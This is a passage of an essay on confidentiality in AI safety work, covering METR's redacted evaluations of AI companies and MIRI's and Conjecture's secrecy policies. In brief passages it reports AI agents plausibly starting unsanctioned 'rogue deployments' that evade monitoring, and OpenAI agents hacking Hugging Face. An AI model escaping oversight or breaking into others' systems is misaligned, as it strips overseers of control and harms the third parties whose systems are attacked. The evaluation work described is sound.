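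These terms don't stop METR from criticizing a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to automate its own research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR considered five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR thought that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR could discuss these weaknesses without revealing how Anthropic trains its models, but criticism is harder to publish when it depends on confidential information.

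### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

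METR first had to agree on terms with each company. Some of its earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval, but the new terms gave the companies no right to approve the public report. In return, METR let them redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.

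Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process for METR, described its limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that AI would act against people's intentions. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said they didn't use such designs. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising, so it had to know roughly what it was looking for before it began.

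METR's contacts passed the questions up through their companies, where lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after these decisions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but did not ask for their approval.

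### Reading the redaction statement

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is much more useful than an unexplained redaction, because readers usually can't tell whether the deleted text was a trivial detail or the best evidence in the report.

Suppose a company tells METR that agents ran 37% of its experiments overnight, unsupervised. The company could let METR publish the number, allow it only without the company's name, or remove it. If the company removed the number and METR thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, METR would tell readers that something was missing. If the number only made a point more vivid, METR might omit it without comment. METR acknowledged that this judgment was subjective, and that companies had removed some interesting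 details with no mention in the report.

When a reader asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR gave examples of less important redactions. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions, but METR can vouch only for the questions it was trying to answer. A reader interested in how the model reasons, for example, might have learned a lot from the longer extracts.

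The statement also can't correct for a company that withdraws. Suppose eight companies join a future assessment and two of them have a serious problem. If one of those two withdraws silently, readers see a problem at one company in seven (14%), when the true share is 25%. METR told readers that companies could do this, which at least warns them that the sample may be biased.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't defend solidly and that had little to do with its main question. A reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of this pilot, since participation was voluntary for all four companies.

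Companies have since made promises that give evaluators more leverage. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that has made this promise needs an evaluator, but it can still choose an undemanding one. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate.

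### The terms of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, METR published "Our approach to working with AI companies", which it presents on its website as its current principles for such work. METR applied them that autumn in a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Under the study's terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material.

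Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, so in principle it could have removed an embarrassing number as easily as a trade secret. METR couldn't restore the number, but it could tell readers that a finding depended on information they weren't allowed to see. A company that removes embarrassing evidence therefore risks making readers suspect something worse.

This remedy is weaker if METR can't explain what is missing. If METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a graph showing how one training method improved with more computing power, competitors would learn that the method was worth trying. METR said some redactions in its report on Anthropic were hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide. Conjecture had the same difficulty when it told employees not to reveal which published techniques interested the company.

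### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a much more worrying redaction statement than the one in May. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted these details because they were confidential and might help competitors speed up their own work.

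METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks for the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

Most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR included a table that separates the important evidence it could discuss from the evidence it couldn't. A similar comparison for three of its findings shows how much readers have to take on trust.

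| Finding | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | A benchmark index that rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and estimates under other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models, and private evidence beyond the benchmarks |
| AI probably causes about 80% of the current speedup | METR's estimate and some of what employees told it | Some of the evidence METR used to compare AI with other causes |
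| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | METR's conclusion | Anthropic's redactions to the analysis of bottlenecks |

Readers can use the numbers METR published with its first finding to argue that the speedup is smaller than METR thinks. The index combines results from many benchmarks, and METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the increase. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

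The finding on bottlenecks is the most important of the three for predicting what happens next, but it is also much harder to dispute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR had found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Someone who expects a shortage of computing power to slow research soon therefore can't see how METR weighed that possibility or whether it missed something.

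Some of the missing evidence never reached METR. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Readers therefore depend on both what Anthropic chose to show METR and what it let METR publish.

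### What readers still gained

The redacted assessment gave the public information that could not have been worked out from released models. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that much harder to believe, and adding the latest scores raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

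METR's access also showed that Anthropic had been too vague in public. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

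"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of a speedup of either 1.2 or 1.97, but a reader would probably react very differently to the two numbers. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It was able to publish the more precise figure without explaining which research methods produced the speedup.

Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Without access to the private report, METR would have had a much weaker basis for saying so.

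### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the Anthropic assessment came out, argued that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, a practice Cotra called evidence transparency. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment.

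Cotra compared the work that evaluators should do now to science, in which researchers come up with hypotheses and look for many kinds of evidence. She thought this work was more urgent than checking companies' safety claims. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but nobody has written equivalent rules for this kind of AI risk.

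She expected companies to learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to try them. Competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing such information privately, so they often learn from public papers and reports, which tend to leave out the practical details. She also expected that independent scientists could take part in setting safety standards. They have less to gain than company employees do from faster AI development, so they might strike a different balance between speed and safety.

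The third benefit is that outsiders could judge the evaluators. If METR published only a verdict, readers would struggle to tell whether it had investigated well. A company could then hire a friendlier evaluator, get a reassuring verdict, and present it as equally good. Publishing the evidence makes poor or timid work easier to spot. It also protects a good evaluator that reaches a reassuring conclusion, because readers can see its reasons.

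Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to leave some things out. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

The November assessment falls well short of that standard. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. That reading calls for caution, because evidence with several plausible interpretations may not settle much. Outside scientists would be most useful for this kind of evidence, but they can't see it. METR acknowledged that the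 redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

### A small group with the evidence

Confidentiality also affected the research before anyone outside METR read it. While METR was working on the Frontier Risk Report, companies could still redact anything they had shared. For months, only a "tiny silo" at METR, as Cotra called it, could see and discuss all of the information. After the companies finished their redactions, the team could talk to more people, and new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up.

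Those ideas came only after the redactions were finished, when METR had already sent the questionnaire and received answers that lawyers had checked. If a colleague had pointed out in the first month that a question was too narrow, METR might have been able to ask the companies a better one. Conjecture's short access lists had a similar drawback, but its project members could ask to add someone who might help, whereas METR had to respect its agreements with four companies.

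METR also restricts what its employees say in conversation. In its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) tells staff to base comments about AI companies on public information. An employee can say, for example, that one company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official statements, employees should avoid saying that no company has a model close to being able to do some task, because listeners could reasonably assume that METR knows what every company has in private. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

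The rule protects companies' secrets, but it limits what the people who know most about unreleased models can say. When people without access speculate about what a company has built, a METR employee who knows they are wrong may be unable to correct them.

Cotra would have preferred much more openness. She was responding to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to jointly regulate advanced AI and let each other see all AI research. Outsiders could then look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies could point out violations as they happened. Cotra conceded that this would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. In practice, she expected a more limited arrangement built on outside evaluators such as METR.

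### The companies' case for redaction

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help people misuse AI and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it offers outside evaluators deep access so that they can study the information and share reasoned conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees and said that METR would publish the results.

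Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the November redactions. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Many alignment researchers should find that second argument familiar. If Anthropic has learned how to make AI much more useful in AI research, publishing the method could speed up every competitor. Conjecture would have presumed a new method for faster training was an infohazard, and MIRI would probably have kept it internal under its 2018 policy. Someone who supports those policies can't easily object to Anthropic's redactions on principle.

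But a redaction that slows down competitors also protects Anthropic's lead. As with Conjecture's secrets, outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, and Anthropic may not always be able to separate them either. The conflict is strongest when an evaluator studies how fast a company is progressing, because the evidence that would convince a skeptic, such as how much each use of AI has sped up research, is also what a competitor would most like to know. A report on whether agents disobey instructions can probably include more of its evidence, because competitors don't learn how to train a better model from examples of disobedience.

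Companies also have to worry about leaks. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believed neither group had obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator depends on security it doesn't control, so it has some reason to limit what it shares even if it trusts the evaluator.

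In October 2025, METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). It found the redactions justified on balance by reasons that Anthropic had stated publicly. For the November assessment, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa.

A second evaluator could do some of the checking that the public can't. If it saw the same private evidence and estimated a speedup of 1.3, readers would learn that the result depends heavily on who interprets the evidence. If it independently estimated 2, they could be somewhat more confident in METR's judgment. Either result could be published without giving competitors the underlying data, though each additional evaluator would increase the risk of a leak.

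### Chosen secrecy and imposed secrecy

METR can't publish what Anthropic redacted, even if it later concludes that the public urgently needs it. Anthropic, the company being evaluated, makes that decision. MIRI, by contrast, can publish the research it withheld after 2018 whenever it chooses. Its leaders had their own reasons to avoid scrutiny, since unpublished work is hard for donors to judge, but they weren't protecting a commercial lead over other AI developers.

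Under its terms, METR can alert readers to missing information better than MIRI or Conjecture did. It can attach a warning to a particular report and say whether the findings depend on the withheld evidence. MIRI announced its general policy but did not list the results it withheld, and Conjecture did not disclose even how many secret projects it had.

METR can more easily indicate what evidence is missing because it investigates a stated question. Readers of the November assessment know that the missing evidence concerns the speed of AI research at Anthropic, so they can judge which conclusions to treat cautiously. If MIRI had published the titles of its secret results, other researchers might have learned where to look. MIRI could have disclosed some general facts, such as roughly how many results it was withholding, at much less risk.

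A visible redaction also gives someone with more authority a reason to ask for the missing text. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He then suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

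## Effects on outside scrutiny, funding and hiring

Donors to a secretive nonprofit can only decide whether to give it money. They can't force it to hand over redacted evidence, as Congress might be able to do with Anthropic. MIRI is the most useful example because it depended on donations, kept most of its research secret after 2018, and had supporters who publicly explained why they did or didn't give.

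### A donor's view before and after 2018

Starting in 2016, a longtime MIRI donor published an annual review of AI safety charities on the EA Forum. He read each organization's papers and compared them with its budget.

MIRI was hard to assess even before it adopted the policy. In his 2017 review, the donor described its work as technical and abstract, with few immediate uses that would let an outsider judge its quality. When he asked for its main achievements that year, MIRI pointed to posts on its own research forum, which he considered unfinished until someone wrote them up as papers. MIRI's year looked weak to him if he counted only papers, but much more productive if he included the posts. He worried that MIRI might produce valuable work that outsiders found increasingly hard to follow.

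An expert with enough time could at least have read those posts, but after November 2018 even experts outside MIRI couldn't read most of its research. The reviewer had expected MIRI to do secret research in addition to its public programs, but now it would keep nearly everything secret. He thought secrecy might be necessary, but he also saw worse possible explanations. MIRI might have found nothing worth publishing, it might enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets, or it might be hiding something bad.

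He had donated to MIRI for many years, but in 2018 he decided he couldn't do so "in good faith" without more disclosure. He also noted that MIRI already had large reserves and one of the biggest budgets in the field. He gave instead to two groups whose research he could read, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. This is direct evidence that MIRI lost a donor because of its secrecy, although he might have given less anyway because of the reserves.

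A year later his opinion of the policy had hardly changed, even though he thought "Risks from Learned Optimization", which MIRI had published, was excellent. He also discussed two academic critiques of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice. He thought they were mostly wrong but convincingly showed that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the philosophy they were criticizing. He suspected that secrecy had since made MIRI more isolated. But MIRI published its paper on the theory in 2017, before it adopted the policy, so the policy can't explain the original misunderstanding.

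### How much checking MIRI lost

A reader of the 2019 review doubted that secrecy had deprived MIRI of much useful criticism. Most academics and companies had ignored its research when it was public. A few outsiders, such as Paul Christiano, had engaged with it, but mainly to say they didn't see why the approach would work. The reader thought these outsiders were unlikely to go further and prove that it would fail.

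Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds AI safety work, made many criticisms of MIRI's research in an early review, which led to a grant of $500,000. MIRI then released its paper on logical induction. In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because the paper had impressed one reviewer. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety, was much less optimistic. He put the chance that MIRI's main theoretical program would be very helpful at about 10%.

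One published result and one enthusiastic reader seem to have increased MIRI's income substantially. Few people checked MIRI's work, but a favorable opinion from just one of them could bring in millions of dollars. A withheld result couldn't help MIRI raise money this way unless MIRI showed it to someone the funder trusted.

### Where the money came from

MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, the year it announced its nondisclosure policy, and reported about $6.4 million two years later. About $4.3 million of the 2018 total had arrived by late November, when MIRI had only just announced the policy, according to its fundraising appeal that year (MIRI (2018)).

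| Source | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1.4 million | $4.38 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker | not listed | $0.9 million |
| Everyone else | $3.7 million | about $1.1 million |
| Total | $5.1 million | about $6.4 million |

MIRI became much more dependent on Open Philanthropy's judgment as Open Philanthropy's share of its funding rose from 27% to 69%. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had planned to cover roughly half of MIRI's budget, but its 2020 support equaled about 59% of the slightly over $7.4 million that MIRI spent that year.

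MIRI acknowledged that some smaller donors held back because they couldn't see the research, but most of the drop in the table has other possible explanations. About $1 million of the 2018 money came from one anonymous cryptocurrency investor, and $951,000 came in during MIRI's annual fundraiser. MIRI held no formal fundraiser in 2020 because its research plans were unsettled. Two grants recommended by the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from many donors, added $529,000. Even allowing for some overlap, these amounts together are nearly as large as the whole drop.

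The number of donors was also falling before the policy could have had much effect. MIRI had 637 contributors in 2018, 16% fewer than in 2017, mostly because it attracted fewer new ones. It had received an unusual amount of cryptocurrency in 2017, when prices were high. The figures show that a secretive organization could still raise a lot of money with a large funder's support, but not how much more MIRI would have raised if it had published.

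### Reasons to fund research without seeing it

Donors could still judge MIRI by its past work. In a later online discussion, one participant said Eliezer Yudkowsky had something like academic tenure, because he had shown publicly that he understood the alignment problem and donors then supported him without asking to see each new idea. The participant thought this might be the best available arrangement if some ideas are too dangerous to share.

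But he also thought that funding someone's secret research shouldn't mean taking instructions based on it. A university can give a mathematician tenure without asking her colleagues to accept a theorem she won't show them. Similarly, a donor might fund MIRI's research and still ignore its advice about other projects when that advice rests on secret results.

Donors could also read MIRI's reports on its own progress. The charity reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's admission that 2019 had gone slowly, because he thought such reports mostly reflect how much an organization likes to promote itself. The reader who doubted that secrecy had much reduced scrutiny disagreed, and thought a disappointing report was more credible than a cheerful one because it wasn't an obvious way to win over donors. He feared that without such reports, MIRI might reveal after five years that it had long considered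 the research doomed.

A year later MIRI announced that the research had largely failed. No outsider could have discovered this, so the announcement is fairly good evidence that its leaders were honest with donors, but much weaker evidence that they could judge their own progress. The year before, they had been disappointed with their concrete results but still felt they were making steady progress. A donor who relied on that sincere feeling would have been misled.

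A researcher whose work MIRI funded suggested a stricter test, judging an organization by its public output whether or not it also does secret work. Suppose an organization spends $6 million a year, and a donor thinks its published research is worth $4 million. Donating looks bad unless the secret research is worth at least $2 million. If the published research were worth $7 million, the donor could support the organization without knowing anything about the secret research. This test protects donors from empty claims, but it penalizes an organization whose best work really is too dangerous to publish.

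### Claims that nobody can test

The charity reviewer saw a dilemma for donors. Funding anyone who says their work is important and must stay secret would attract charlatans, but refusing would pressure honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas in return for money.

In his 2019 review, he also complained that secrecy hid the best research and made the field look unproductive, just after worrying that there might be no good research to hide. A donor who can't see the work has to allow for both possibilities. It may be worthless, in which case the donor's money is wasted, or excellent, in which case potential recruits and other researchers never see it.

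Suppose 100 groups each claim to have a secret insight that would be dangerous to explain, and five of them are right. Because all 100 make the same claim, a donor can't use it to choose between them, and each still has a 5% chance of being right. Now suppose each group gives a private demonstration, which 80% of the groups with a real insight pass, along with 5% of the others. On average, four groups with a real insight and 4.75 without one pass. A group that passes therefore has about a 46% chance of being right, which might be enough to justify a grant.

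Former employees can't always settle whether an organization's private research is good. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, later wrote that she didn't believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She acknowledged that disillusionment might have affected her judgment, and she had left before MIRI did most of that private research.

### Confidential reviewers and demonstrations

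The charity reviewer proposed that major donors could read the secret research and tell smaller donors whether it was worth supporting. MIRI had not told him of any such arrangement.

METR has done something similar with AI companies' confidential evidence, though it also publishes what it can. Conjecture planned to consult trusted outsiders before making private work public, mainly to prevent harmful releases. A donor wouldn't necessarily have learned from this whether the research was good, especially if the work was never considered for release.

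The verdict on a project depends heavily on who reviews it. People at or advising Open Philanthropy disagreed widely about MIRI's research even though they could all read it. If only one of them had seen a secret project, a small donor could not have known whether the others would agree. Three reviewers working separately would give a better idea of how uncertain the verdict was, but each additional reviewer could leak the secret. They would also need to be independent, which is difficult in a field where many experts are friends or depend on the same funders.

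Demonstrations work best when a secret method produces a result that is easy to measure. A group with a faster training method could train a standard model in front of an observer and show how much computing power the training used. MIRI's theoretical work offered much less to demonstrate, since a promising foundation for a new kind of AI may produce no impressive results for years. A public demonstration can also be dangerous, because competitors learn from it that the method exists and is worth looking for.

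An organization can also publish other work that requires the same skills. MIRI did some of this with its public papers, but a good theorem doesn't establish that a separate software project is going well.

### Sealed predictions and later release

A group could prove what it knew at a certain date without revealing it right away. It would write down a discovery or prediction and run the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It would then publish the string and keep the document secret. If anyone changed even one letter of the document, the string would almost certainly no longer match. The group should add random text to the document before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the published string.

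Connor Leahy has claimed that EleutherAI discovered chain-of-thought prompting before anyone else. If the group had sealed a description of the technique at the time, it could have opened the description later to prove the date.

Sealed predictions are easy to misuse. A group could seal ten contradictory forecasts and later open only the correct one. To convince outsiders, it would have to announce how many documents it had sealed and promise to open all of them by a fixed date. That promise is hard to make if the information might still be dangerous on that date. Neither MIRI's policy nor Conjecture's included such a system. The closest equivalent was MIRI's public forecasts of its own progress, which MIRI soon dropped.

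Releasing the research later would let outsiders judge it properly, but somebody has to remember to do it. The charity reviewer knew of at least one case in 2010 of MIRI withholding something because it might be dangerous. As far as he knew, MIRI still hadn't released it in 2018, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten about it. An organization could reduce the risk of forgetting by giving each withheld result a review date and leaving the list with a trusted outsider. The review would not have to end in release, but someone would have to make the decision again.

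### Hiring for a secret project

MIRI wanted to grow quickly because its new research needed more people. In its 2017 fundraiser, it set a goal of adding ten research staff by the end of 2019. By the end of November 2018, it had hired three, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. In its review of that year, MIRI thought it would most likely hire six to eight in total by the deadline, though nine or ten was still possible. Its research team later had about 20 people, but that figure doesn't show how many were new or whether MIRI reached its goal.

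The slow start is weak evidence of the public policy's effect, since MIRI made all three hires before or just after announcing it. There was also no obvious shortage of interest. More than 170 people applied for 30 places in a summer program that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, compared with 50 applications for 20 places in 2017.

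MIRI also ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018. One participant joined full time, four took internships, and about ten others seemed likely to join within a year. MIRI hosted nine research interns for an average of two and a half months each, wanted to hire three of them, and had made offers to two by the time it published its review.

Internships let MIRI judge people whom it might otherwise have gotten to know through open collaboration. They accounted for about $170,000 of MIRI's recruitment spending above its original 2018 budget. MIRI had unexpected money from the year before and would probably have spent more on recruitment anyway, so not all of this was a cost of secrecy.

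Secrecy probably affected hiring for some jobs more than others. For its new program, MIRI wanted strong programmers, who could apply without a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. For its older theoretical work, it generally hired people it had met through visits, summer programs, local groups and public discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Those discussions let newcomers work on real problems before anyone offered them a job. If MIRI stopped publishing such problems, it would lose a way to find theorists, even if programmers kept applying.

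Taylor's decision to join MIRI shows how public ideas can attract staff. In 2015 she chose MIRI over a higher-paying offer from Google because she thought alignment was important and wanted to work with people who shared the ideas in Yudkowsky's online essays. A programmer considering the secret program in 2019 could read those essays too, but not the research she would be working on. She would have to trust the people at MIRI more than Taylor did, or learn enough during a trial to decide.

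### Keeping some researchers public

MIRI let some staff make their research public. Evan Hubinger, who had interned there in 2018 and co-written "Risks from Learned Optimization", kept his research public after he joined. This let donors and potential recruits read some of MIRI's research, although MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the rest.

In 2020 Hubinger published an overview comparing the strengths and weaknesses of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He also developed two variations on debate, in which AI systems argue to help a human judge. He mentored two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who both published their own work that year. Training outsiders would have been much harder if he couldn't discuss his research with them.

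The arrangement worked partly because much of Hubinger's research examined proposals that other people had already published, so he could say something useful without revealing MIRI's secret research. A programmer writing software for that secret research would have revealed it by working in public. Hubinger's example shows that an organization doesn't need one rule for all its researchers, though not that MIRI could have made everything public.

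The researcher who wanted donors to judge public output published almost everything and didn't pursue ideas that seemed likely to increase risk. This approach avoids the need for secrecy, but Soares feared that avoiding ideas in this way was keeping MIRI's researchers from important insights.

EleutherAI recruited people by letting them start work on its open Discord server before they joined. The group could see contributors' code and how they responded to criticism, and contributors could find out whether they liked the work before giving up another job.

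EleutherAI would be a misleading benchmark for MIRI's hiring, though. Its volunteers could contribute a few hours of programming to a language model project that many people already understood. MIRI wanted full-time staff to work on an unfamiliar theory, and most of the jobs were in Berkeley, where housing is very expensive. It might have struggled to find suitable people even if it had published everything, but it could still have seen more candidates at work before making an offer.

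### The departures of 2020

Some of MIRI's staff left in 2020, but it is hard to blame secrecy because MIRI had by then dropped its new research program as its main focus. It said some people were leaving because its plans no longer suited their skills. An open organization might well have lost the same people after a project failed.

In March, MIRI responded to the pandemic by moving most of its operations to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in small quarantine groups. Relocation and safety precautions account for much of its spending above the expected $6.8 million. Many researchers found the quieter setting surprisingly productive, and MIRI considered leaving Berkeley.

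MIRI thought these groups had helped people test their assumptions and change direction faster, and counted the decision to abandon the main program as the biggest such change. Living together may have given the researchers some of the frequent criticism that others get from outsiders. But the project they were reviewing had already gone slowly for three years, so they might have made the same decision in their old office.

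People who left a secret program would have had less to show their next employer. An engineer can point to published code even after two years on a failed project, but an engineer from MIRI's secret program would have to rely on a reference from someone at MIRI who could describe her skills and not what she had built. This would be less of a problem for someone like Kmett, who had a strong reputation before joining, than for a person in their first job.

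### Taylor's account of secrecy inside MIRI

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes Taylor's time at MIRI before it announced the 2018 policy, when it was developing these habits. She wrote that MIRI had become very secretive by 2017 and that she learned almost nothing about the secret projects many of her colleagues were working on.

According to Taylor, managers told her and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force a colleague with a secret project to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar work in touch.

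A rule like this keeps a refusal to answer from revealing the secret, but it makes collaboration depend heavily on one executive. A team of 20 researchers has 190 possible pairs, and the executive would have to notice which pairs could help each other, often in areas that both researchers understood better than the executive. Two researchers could spend months on the same problem if the executive missed the connection.

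Taylor also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because they feared that serious discussion of the subject would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. By her account, people in executive roles also discouraged her from saying things that might damage the reputation of MIRI or CFAR.

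This last complaint is about hiding criticism, which mainly protects the organization, whereas keeping technical infohazards secret may protect the public. Taylor argued that people can't properly challenge limits on what they may say unless they are free to discuss those limits. Conjecture's written policy distinguished more clearly between infohazards and criticism.

### Replies to Taylor

A former colleague who had worked at MIRI for almost exactly the same period as Taylor agreed with her that it had become more secretive, and said that Soares and Yudkowsky had told the team some ideas might have to stay private. But he didn't remember anyone telling him that he couldn't know, even in broad terms, what a colleague was working on, though he said his memory might be wrong. He had also sometimes been deliberately vague about whether he knew any secrets, and hoped this hadn't contributed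 to Taylor's impression.

Taylor connected the change to a growing belief at MIRI that AGI was near. Her colleague thought the main worry was the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which either company might immediately use any new advance.

Soares wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he felt she had misunderstood or misrepresented some of their conversations. He said the colleague's reply more or less matched his own memory. The example he discussed in detail was about a possible plan for using advanced AI safely, not the rule against asking questions, so his reply gives some support to the colleague's version but doesn't directly settle whether managers gave Taylor that instruction.

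Both versions could be partly true. A manager might have given the instruction to only some researchers, or Taylor might have taken a general request for caution as a firm rule. In 2018 Soares described the new policy as a way for researchers to share ideas freely with each other, which sounds very different from the environment Taylor remembered. MIRI may have become more open internally after she left, or different projects may have had different rules.

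The debate soon moved to other subjects. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had left out important information about the causes of other events she described. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), noting that her first post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61 since his comment, whose own score had reached 382. These votes show that many readers found his criticism persuasive, but they are little evidence of whether her description of MIRI's secrecy was accurate.

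In 2018, the charity reviewer wondered whether donors could count on MIRI's employees to expose wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Taylor later wrote that fear was a large part of why she said so little in the four years after she left, although she hadn't been pressured to sign a nondisclosure agreement on leaving. Donors therefore can't infer from former employees' silence that all is well.

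She didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and said she had done some of her best research there. She also thought ordinary companies, start-ups and universities had serious problems of their own. Many of her friends belonged to the same small community as her colleagues, so criticizing MIRI could have harmed her socially even if it had kept no technical secrets. Secrecy may have made this worse by limiting whom she could ask for a second opinion, but it's unclear from her account how much of the difficulty came from secrecy and how much from the small community.

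### Isolation and stress

Conjecture expected its secrecy rules to be hard on employees, warning that people who can't talk about what they are doing and thinking may find it emotionally draining. Most of its staff were young, and many had moved from other countries, so they socialized mostly with colleagues. Much of that socializing was talk about projects and ideas, which the policy restricted.

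The company thought employees would be at greater risk if they worked mainly on secret projects, if those projects were long or frightening, or if their trusted friends weren't allowed to know. It didn't want to remove the difficulty completely, because it thought people should feel the seriousness of keeping a secret. It preferred not to hire anyone who found this too hard, but admitted that it couldn't select people perfectly, since most candidates wouldn't know in advance how they would cope.

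Conjecture considered giving people some public work alongside their secret projects and letting colleagues who were used to talking openly work on the same secret. It also considered adding a trusted person to a project for emotional support, who would know roughly what the project was about but none of the technical details. Conjecture didn't promise to take any of these steps, but two employees volunteered as confidants for anyone who didn't want to raise a concern with the company's leaders.

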